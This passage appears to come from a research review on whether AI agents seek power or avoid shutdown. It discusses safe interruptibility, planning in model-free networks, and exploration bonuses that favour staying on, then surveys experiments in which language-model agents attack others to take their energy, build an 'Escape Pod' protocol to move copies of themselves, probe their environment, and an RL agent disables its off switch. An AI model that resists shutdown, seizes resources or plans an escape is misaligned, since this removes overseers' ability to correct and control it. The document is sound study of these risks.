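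Planning ahead doesn't always lead an agent to avoid interruption, though. Orseau and Armstrong also consider an idealised planner that no real computer could run. It searches a list of all computable deterministic environments for the first that fits everything it has observed, then follows the best plan for that environment, with occasional bursts of random exploration. They prove that a slightly modified version is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, meaning that any shortfall in its own policy, averaged over time, shrinks to zero. This holds because interruptions count as the agent's own actions and it plans as if it will choose all its future actions itself, so it can predict the world very well and still be unprepared for the next interruption.

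The proof therefore depends on the agent not representing its operators and its off switch as parts of the world, so it does not cover a planner that does. Yudkowsky adds that a sufficiently advanced system that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want to keep it. Orseau and Armstrong say that interruptions known in advance, such as one every night at 2am, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for them without resisting.

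### Plans in networks trained without a model

"Model-free" refers only to how an agent learns. A table of values can't store a plan, but a large neural network trained this way might learn to plan if planning earned more reward.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The network had a memory and processed each position three times before moving. It trained on 250 million moves, with no model of the game and no built-in search.

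The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's internal activity. One set of probes predicted, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Their predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before starting, its plans improved.

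A probe might detect a pattern that has no influence on behaviour, so the researchers also altered the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, it took the short route. The researchers then changed the network's activity so that it represented the start of the long route and no longer represented the short one. Making this change in the network's last layer caused the agent to solve the level by the long route in 98.8% of the walking cases and 80.6% of the box cases. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%.

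In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network. They sorted its 96 internal channels by hand and found 59 that hold planned moves. When they erased what these channels carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the gap, since doing this to a random 37 of the 59 still reduced the success rate by 41.3%. The network's weights encode which square each move leads to, which is part of a model of the game. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so another route can take over. The researchers found the same kinds of mechanism in four more separately trained networks.

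This is strong evidence against assuming that a network trained without a model acts out of habit. These networks predict where moves lead and abandon plans that won't work, although nobody built a planner into them. Bush and colleagues found that the network also planned when the game was changed, in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appeared or disappeared.

However, these networks plan only about boxes, walls and squares, and nothing in either study suggests that they could represent their own shutdown. Sokoban also rewards planning unusually heavily, and the networks, which repeat the same computation several times per move, are well suited to planning. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

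Recent work on language models shows why it matters to alter a plan as well as read it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studied three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. It found that information about a later part of the output was often readable from a model's activity, but that this information controlled the output in fewer places, and only in models of particular sizes and designs. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found that language models trained on examples of plans learn to represent which actions are valid. This representation was most consistent across training runs when the examples included random walks that explored more of the problem. Such a representation is useful for planning, but a system could have it and still choose its actions by routine.

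### Model-free training on the two-step task

Networks can also look model-based in the test researchers use on people. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) argue that learning from reward can create a second, more efficient learning algorithm inside a network. The first algorithm slowly adjusts the network's connections over many episodes. The second works within an episode, through changes in the network's activity that keep track of its recent choices and rewards.

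In their simulation of the two-step task, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each. They then fixed its connections and tested it on 300 more episodes, so it could learn further only through changes in its activity. The network behaved like a model-based learner. After an unusual transition that led to a win, it tended to switch its first choice, whereas people show a mixture of model-based and model-free behaviour. A replication, *two step task*, trained eight networks for twice as many episodes and reproduced the published result. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) had already reported the effect on a version of the task that favours planning, using A2C, the algorithm that learned to disable the off switch.

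This evidence is weaker than that from the Sokoban studies. After a million practice trials, a network could have learned a fixed rule, such as "switch after an unusual transition and a win", without working out any consequences. The two-step task can't easily distinguish such a rule from planning because its structure never changes. The rule would fail as soon as the usual transitions became the unusual ones.

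A single network can also be designed to show both kinds of behaviour. The review *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes one with two pathways. The first learns a default policy under pressure to keep it simple, and the second learns to depart from the default when the goal requires it. On the two-step task, the first pathway shows the model-free pattern and the second the model-based one. Habit in this network comes from the limit on complexity. If the same is true of other systems, the share of habit in a trained agent depends less on whether its algorithm is model-free than on how strongly the network is pushed towards simple policies.

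### Reward and the goals of a trained agent

If a network can learn to plan, it matters what it plans for. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, who also worked on the retargetability theorems, argues that training doesn't by default produce "reward optimizers". In training, reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to act as it did, and those computations may have nothing to do with reward. An agent that gets reward for eating pizza may simply come to want pizza. Turner would call it a reward optimizer only if it would reliably choose reward without the pizza over pizza without the reward.

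He later specified that the argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods. It is weaker for a system like AlphaZero, the board-game program, which searches for the moves with the best predicted results as it plays. Such a system does aim at something close to its training signal, because its designers built the search around that signal.

The Sokoban network is a modest example of what Turner describes. In training, each step reduced its reward by 0.1, so it should have valued shorter routes more highly. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in its planning channels don't reflect route length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because its search grows from both ends, and a short route joins up first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. Reward had produced behaviour that looked like a preference for speed, although the network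 didn't value speed in its plans. Q-learning at the fork departs from reward in a different way, since it keeps taking the path that gives less reward.

Turner's argument gives us less reason to expect a trained agent to seize power just to secure its own reward signal. But it doesn't remove instrumental pressure in general. An agent that wants to eat pizza, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't eat any afterwards. And since many different goals are compatible with the same training, we can't tell from the reward function which goal the agent has, or whether it has one.

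An agent that has learned to disable its off switch may have a trained response to that particular button, or it may want to reach the goal and have worked out that pressing the button helps. The experiments by Leike and colleagues don't distinguish these explanations, because their agent trained and performed in the same small room with the same button. A better test would resemble outcome devaluation. After training, the researchers could disconnect the button, show the agent that it no longer works without letting the agent press it, and provide a new way to prevent the interruption. An agent acting from habit would still go to the old button, while a planner would try the new method the first time it had the chance.

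## Exploration and spontaneous activity

An agent acting from habit repeats what it has done before. To learn anything new, it also has to try other actions, and researchers call several ways of getting it to do so "exploration". The agent may occasionally act at random, receive a bonus for varying its actions, receive a reward for results it failed to predict, or seek positions from which it could bring about many different results. Random actions weaken the link between the agent's goal and what it does. The other methods give it an additional objective, and usually a reason to stay switched on.

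### Random slips and the cliff

The simplest exploration method is ε-greedy. An agent with k actions picks the one it values most with probability 1 − ε + ε/k, and each of the others with probability ε/k. Picking one of the others has no value in itself and, like the lapses in the worked model, makes options less useful.

Slips also make it risky for the agent to be near anything that carries a large penalty. In the cliff-walking task from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent crosses a grid of four rows and twelve columns from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Every move carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start.

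The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff. If the agent slips with probability 0.1, and a slip is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each of the ten cells above the cliff, or about 22% per crossing. Walking one row higher adds only two moves, and a single slip there can't make it fall. Sarsa takes the slips into account and learns to cross well away from the cliff. Q-learning doesn't, so it learns the route along the edge and keeps falling off.

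If a row of off switches replaced the cliff, an agent that allowed for its own slips would go out of its way to avoid the switches, but only if it had something to lose by being off. Slips therefore lead an agent to take more precautions if it already has an incentive to stay on, but they don't create that incentive.

### Entropy bonuses

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a policy picks action a in state s with probability π(a|s), its entropy in that state is

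H = −Σ π(a|s) × ln π(a|s)

where the sum covers all the available actions. Entropy is 0 if the agent always does the same thing. It is highest, at the logarithm of the number of actions, if the agent picks them all equally often. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (2024) gives the usual way to reward it over a fixed number of steps. The agent maximises the expected total of

R + t × H

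where R is the ordinary reward at each step and t is the weight on the bonus.

Suppose that a machine has no goal, so R is always zero. While it is on, it has four equally good actions at each of ten steps. It earns 10 × t × ln 4, or about 13.9t, by choosing among them at random. Once it is off, it can only stay off, which earns nothing because ln 1 is 0.

The policy that maximises this total is random, but it favours staying on by about a million to one. There are 4^10, or about a million, ways to spend ten active steps and only one way to be off, and without rewards the best policy makes them all equally likely. The power-seeking theorems also count options, but only to work out how many goals favour staying on. Here the number of options affects the total being maximised, so the machine doesn't need a goal to favour staying on.

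If the machine does have a goal, its best choice also depends on t, the weight on the bonus. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for shutting down and nothing for staying on. It still does better by staying on if t is above about 0.07.

### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, drop the ordinary reward altogether. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent maximises the expected total, over all future steps, of

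γ^k × [α × entropy of its action + β × entropy of the next state]

where k is the number of steps ahead, γ is the discount rate, and α and β are the weights on varied actions and unpredictable results.

The simulated agents had a limited store of energy and died if it ran out. In one test, an agent could move around four rooms, each with food in a corner. It built up its energy, roamed through all four rooms, and headed almost straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time beside one food source, and one that moved at random starved before exploring much of the arena.

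In another test, the agent was a mouse that had to get past a cat. It often led the cat round an obstacle and then took the food, going clockwise about as often as anticlockwise. A comparison agent rewarded for every step it survived went clockwise about 90% of the time. On a cart with a pole to balance, the occupancy agent swung the pole widely from side to side, while the comparison agent kept it almost upright, as far as possible from the angle that would end the run. The researchers had adjusted how often the comparison agents acted at random so that both kinds of agent survived equally long on average.

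These agents behave playfully, but they are fully goal-directed, and their goal is variety. They eat and avoid the cat for the same kind of reason that Omohundro's chess robot avoids being turned off. Varied behaviour is therefore poor evidence that an agent has only a weak goal. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas, 2026) extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything around them. These agents also switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and their beliefs about where they are.

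An earlier version of the idea came from physics. In 2013, Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed that intelligent behaviour could arise from "causal entropic forces", which push a system towards states with the widest variety of possible futures. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that if random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, and time moves in discrete steps, every state has equally varied futures and the force is zero. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true". Kappen's objection shows that rewarding entropy creates a preference between states only when some offer more variety than others. This is the case in the ten-step example, because the machine has fewer actions when it is off, so the objection doesn't apply there.

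Designers can also remove this preference by changing the bonus. Some methods penalise an agent for departing from a default policy. If the default picks each of k actions equally often, the bonus becomes H − ln k. The machine's maximum bonus is then 0, whether it is on with four actions or off with one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that an agent with only this objective moves at random and does nothing to avoid fatal states.

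### Curiosity

In reinforcement learning, a curious agent is one that gets a reward for being surprised. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the reward as

−ln p(next observation | current observation, action)

where p is the probability that the agent's own predictive model gave to what it then observed. They trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with no other reward. They also removed the signal that tells an agent a game has ended.

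The agents avoided dying anyway, because death took them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In Breakout, for example, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes more complicated the longer the ball stays in play, so a curious agent tries not to lose the ball. One version of the agent outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games.

Burda and colleagues say that for a curiosity-driven agent death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". Permanent shutdown offers nothing new after the first moment, so the agent has a reason to avoid it as long as it expects its surroundings to surprise it. That reason weakens as the agent learns to predict them. If shutdown led to a restart somewhere unfamiliar, the agent would prefer to shut down.

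### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) defines it as

empowerment(s) = max over p of I(action sequence; resulting state)

where p is a probability distribution over sequences of n actions that start in state s. I is mutual information, meaning how much the choice of actions reveals about the state that results. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits mutual information into two parts. One is the variety of states the agent might reach, and the other, which counts against it, is the uncertainty that remains once it has chosen its actions.

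If each sequence of actions always leads to the same state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. For the machine with the off switch, empowerment is ln 9, or about 2.2, while the machine is on and 0 once it is off.

Empowerment is very close to what "power" means in the theorems. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that it was meant to unify drives such as accumulating money, leading a gang and staying healthy. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks power for its own sake, so it needs no other goal and doesn't have to work out what power would be useful for.

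An agent's empowerment also doesn't depend on whether it would use its power well. A machine that will later choose at random among its nine options gains nothing from having them, but its empowerment is still ln 9, because the measure counts what an agent could do, whether or not it does it (*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, 2023). Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues built agents to maximise empowerment. These agents went back and forth between the food and the middle of a room, from which they could reach the most places, and rarely went anywhere else.

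### Four buttons

The differences are easiest to see if the machine is alone in a room with four buttons. The table shows what it gets at each step once it has learned everything it can about the buttons.

| Situation | Entropy bonus | Curiosity reward | Empowerment over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buttons do nothing | t × ln 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Any button gives one of four results at random | t × ln 4 | ln 4 on average | 0 |
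| Each button gives a different result | t × ln 4 | 0 | ln 4 |
| The machine is off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy bonus on actions rewards activity of any kind. It gives the machine a reason to avoid shutdown and to increase the number of actions available to it, whether or not those actions have any effect. A curiosity bonus rewards finding whatever the machine can't yet predict, including pure noise, so it would lead the machine to gather resources only if it needed them to find something new. An empowerment bonus directly rewards the machine for having control over its environment.

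All three can therefore make an agent seek at least some kinds of power even if it has no other goal. If it does have another goal, they add to the instrumental pressure when both favour the same action. Of the forms of exploration discussed here, only random slips weaken the pressure, except near an off switch, where they make the agent more cautious.

These conclusions apply to agents that actually maximise the bonus. Designers often use exploration bonuses in training only to help an agent find ordinary rewards. Turner's argument about reward also applies to bonuses, so an agent trained to be curious may end up valuing something else, such as the places where it used to find surprises.

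### Spontaneous behaviour in mice

Animals also do many things without any evident task or outside reward. In *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023) studied mice exploring a dark, empty arena. A program divided the mice's movements into 37 common "syllables", such as rearing up or grooming, which typically lasted about 0.4 seconds. The researchers recorded dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, the part of the brain that rats seem to need for habits.

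Dopamine rose during nearly every syllable (a brief, recurring unit of movement), by roughly as much as when a mouse ate an unexpected chocolate chip. After an unusually large rise, the mouse's movements became less predictable for the next few seconds, and it used that syllable more over the next few minutes.

To test whether dopamine causes these changes, the researchers used light to trigger its release whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. On average, the mice then performed that syllable more often, and continued to after the stimulation stopped. A Q-learning model with dopamine as its reward also learned to order syllables much as the mice did.

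*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* treats the study as strong evidence that dopamine works as a teaching signal even without obvious rewards. But only some of the mice learned to repeat the chosen syllables, and it is unclear what makes dopamine fluctuate in an empty arena. Markowitz and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that dopamine signals how unexpected a movement was.

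The mice's spontaneous behaviour was therefore not random, but it had no apparent goal either, and in this respect it resembles habit. The study provides little evidence about power, since the arena contained nothing to acquire. But if an animal's internal signals happened to reinforce collecting things, it might accumulate them without an outside reward or a plan to use them.

### Language models with no task

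Several researchers have run language models as agents without giving them anything to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested six leading models three times each. Szeider's prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's last message in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agent could store memories and write to a human operator, but it couldn't act on anything outside the system.

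In seven of the 18 runs, the agent gave itself a project. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, designed an algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote a program to test it, and then looked for bugs. In four runs, the agent experimented on itself, for example by trying to predict its own next action, which it got wrong. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

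No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. When the operator told one of the Claude agents that their exchange couldn't last forever, the agent concluded that the limited time gave the exchange more meaning.

These are weak grounds for saying that such agents don't seek power. Ten cycles is a short time, and the agents could acquire little with the tools they had. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", which is close to assigning it a task.

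*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), a larger study, placed ten models in four simulated workplaces, such as a hospital planning its staffing, where they could read and change files. In 1,800 runs, the prompt let the agent decide what to do. About 80% of these runs reached the turn or time limit without the agent writing any files, although it could have chosen to finish at any point. Much of the activity was rereading files.

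Kozachek and Srivastava also counted "boundary probing", in which an agent tests the limits of its environment. It made up 0.7% of all turns and mostly consisted of reasoning about software that the system had blocked. With the same open-ended prompts, agents probed more often in an empty environment (0.87 turns per run) than in the workplaces (0.34).

The agents that kept going until the limit weren't necessarily trying to survive. Nothing suggests that they valued the extra turns, and an agent that never decides to stop would behave the same way. But the study had no category for acquiring resources or for self-preservation, so it can't rule them out. Many of the models it tested were also small or more than a year old, and current models are far more capable of setting up and completing their own projects.

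### When an agent can run out of energy

Self-preservation does appear in some models when they have no task but can die. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Masumori and Ikegami put language-model agents in a grid world where every step used energy and agents that ran out died. The prompt described the world and the available actions but didn't tell the agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, they reproduced and shared it without being told to.

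The researchers then put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no way to find more. An agent could attack the other and take its energy, or share its own. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

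The results come from only six trials per model and prompt, so the exact percentages mean little. The effect of calling the scenario a game suggests that GPT-4o was responding partly to the kind of story it seemed to be in. A prompt that mentions energy, death and attacks may also suggest the goal of surviving without stating it. Even so, the attacks show that a model doesn't need an assigned goal to take resources from others.

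In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each had a budget that paid for its activity, and running out counted as death. The software's standard prompt included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition or power-seeking. About a month into the run, the researchers replaced this instruction with a description of the agents as "artificial life". Afterwards, the agents did much more on their own initiative, although other changes to the system may have contributed.

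The agents made some efforts to acquire money and survive. One sold a book of its essays for $5. Together they built an "Escape Pod" protocol, which would let an encrypted copy of an agent move elsewhere once the others agreed that its host machine had died. None earned enough to support itself, so the researchers began paying each an allowance. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they were monitoring the agents and could stop them at any time. They had also designed the whole system around the agents' survival, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have tried to survive without that encouragement.

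## How goal-directed language-model agents are

The results of the worked model depend mainly on what share of an agent's decisions its goal controls. Nobody has measured that share directly in a language-model agent. Researchers have measured how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, how fully the agent uses its abilities, how consistent its mistakes are, and whether it keeps to its goal under pressure. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

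### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) uses this idea to define a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

They start with a utility function that the agent might be pursuing, and work out how an agent pursuing it would behave at every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random policy that earns that much utility on average, so the prediction assumes as little as possible about the agent. For a single decision, these are the Boltzmann-rational policies, with a different temperature for each level. The score compares the best of these predictions with a blind guess:

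MEG = max over predictions of the average of [ln(predicted probability of the agent's action) − ln(1/k)]

Here k is the number of available actions, and the average is over what the agent actually does. If there are several decisions, their terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction of its move has an average log probability of −0.50. A blind guess has −0.69, so the mouse's MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would get the maximum score, 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because MEG doesn't distinguish between seeking something and avoiding it.

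An agent's MEG score can fall much faster than the share of decisions its goal controls. A mouse that goes for the cheese with probability 0.6, and otherwise picks a side at random, finds the cheese 80% of the time. Its goal controls 60% of its choices, but it gets only 28% of the maximum MEG score. MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents in a small grid world, where the agent had to reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. An agent that moved at random 10% of the time had a MEG score of 2.4 with respect to the environment's own reward, and one that moved at random half the time scored 0.20.

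Habit lowers the MEG score only if the situation varies. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the cheese could be on either side, but would get the maximum score if the cheese were always on the left. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the situations in which the agent acts, and suggest that changing the environment might help separate true goals from spurious ones. Outcome devaluation is a test of this kind.

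One of their theorems is relevant to instrumental convergence. If an agent's actions affect its final goal only through some intermediate result, its behaviour looks at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate result as towards the final goal. For example, a trader might care only about a charity and be able to help it only by making money. Someone who saw just the trades couldn't tell whether the trader wanted money as a means or for its own sake. We therefore couldn't tell from a high score for pursuing money whether an agent would stop once money no longer served its final goal.

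MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only on simple policies in the grid world. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces would reveal little, since any policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MEG may also be impractical to calculate in large environments.

### One behaviour, many goals

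Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be trying to get that particular piece, get any cheese, stop being hungry, or keep the cheese from other mice. All of these goals predict the same run. Inferring goals is even harder when animals reason about each other. If one mouse sees another move away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the calculations needed to account for such reasoning quickly become intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a system fits the model researchers chose for it, not a property of the system itself.

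An agent's behaviour leaves its final goal uncertain. This matters less for power-seeking than for most questions about goals, because a mouse that wants this piece of cheese and a mouse that wants any cheese both have to stay alive to eat it. An evaluator can therefore test whether an agent protects its ability to act without knowing its final goal. The uncertainty matters more when the evaluator has to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, where different goals may lead to different actions.

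Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, since very different internal arrangements can produce the same behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against looking inside, because the classifiers used the raw weights of separately trained networks. Researchers who studied the Sokoban networks looked at activity within one network at a time, and could read its plans and change its route by altering them.

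### Using abilities fully

An agent may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability, however committed it is to the goal. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

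A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did the task imperfectly.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by 10%. Averaging four halves that error. They first tested how accurately the model measures when that is its only job. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's 17 cm and the model's 16.5 cm, the model would score 1.5/2, or 0.75.

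In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, the environment sometimes changed the model's actions or inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short on at least some tasks. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and started building anyway.

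The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable trait. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it performed well below what its abilities allowed.

Bostrom expects agents to value information, among other things, as a means to their goals. These models collected less of it than their goal called for, although measuring more would only have taken extra steps. This is some evidence that an agent can understand that a means would be useful and still not pursue it.

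Everitt and colleagues themselves raise another explanation for the low scores, which is that developers may have trained the models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly. A model that weighs accuracy against brevity may still be fully goal-directed. Its low score would then be weak evidence of what it would do if it had a strong reason to seek power.

### A key with no door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with an examination of the model's internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

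They then added a key, which the agent needed in some grids to open a door on the way to the goal but which had no use in others.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Runs that picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| There is a key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two routes without the key | 75.5% | – |

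In the grids with a key but no door, under 3% of the agent's moves were mistakes on average, but 75% of those mistakes took it towards the key. Some would have done so by chance. The agent also picks up the key automatically when it enters the key's square, so some pickups may not have been deliberate. The two-route grids provide some further evidence that the key attracted the agent, because an agent with no interest in the key, and no other preference between the routes, would take the route with the key only about half the time.

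Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. If so, the behaviour resembles a habit of collecting things that are usually useful. Keys help in many games whatever the player wants to do next, and the model was drawn to one even when it was useless, much as the consultant kept taking contracts after he no longer needed the money.

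The resemblance is incomplete. The model left the key alone in 83% of the runs without a door, so its tendency to pick it up was weak. In the other runs, it may have wrongly concluded that it needed the key, which would be bad planning rather than habit. A variant of outcome devaluation could help separate these explanations. The prompt could state that the key does nothing and that picking it up loses points, and the researchers could check whether the model understood this before it moved. If it still went for the key, habit would be the better explanation. A key in a grid world is also a very limited form of power. It would be more worrying if agents collected passwords, money or access rights that their tasks didn't require.

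To find out why the agent made mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% to 76% of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. In those cases, the agent may have been heading for its goal using an inaccurate internal map.

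This figure probably overstates how many mistakes came from an inaccurate map. Two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, so a wrong move will sometimes fit an inaccurate map by chance. Over all its moves, the model's choices matched the reconstructed grid slightly less well than the real one. Altering the activity in a single layer also didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't shown that this map controls its behaviour.

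They also found traces of plans. A decoder given the model's activity from before its written reasoning predicted the model's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guesses. With activity from after the reasoning, the decoder's accuracy on the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but it was worse at predicting longer sequences.

### Mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next

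If an agent makes a different mistake every time it tries a task, it may not be pursuing a wrong goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", with actions that serve no goal. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

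error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by mean squared error, which is the sum of squared bias and variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a mean squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same mean squared error, all of it from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

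The researchers adapted this split to each kind of task. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Difficulty could explain part of this, since harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, those with longer-than-median reasoning had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

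Coherence did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend there was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

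Averaging several attempts, known as ensembling, reduced the inconsistency. With o4-mini on science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. If half of a model's error came from variance, averaging 32 attempts would leave variance as about 3% of the remaining error. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo an action and try again.

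Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They add that this depends on what the training rewards, and they expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve.

### Inconsistent errors and consistent aims

The paper soon drew criticism from a blogger, RobertM, who argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that it switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet would hardly ever go wrong. According to *From drift to hot mess failures*, one of the “Hot Mess” paper's authors has since suggested a narrower label, something like error-consistency across samples.

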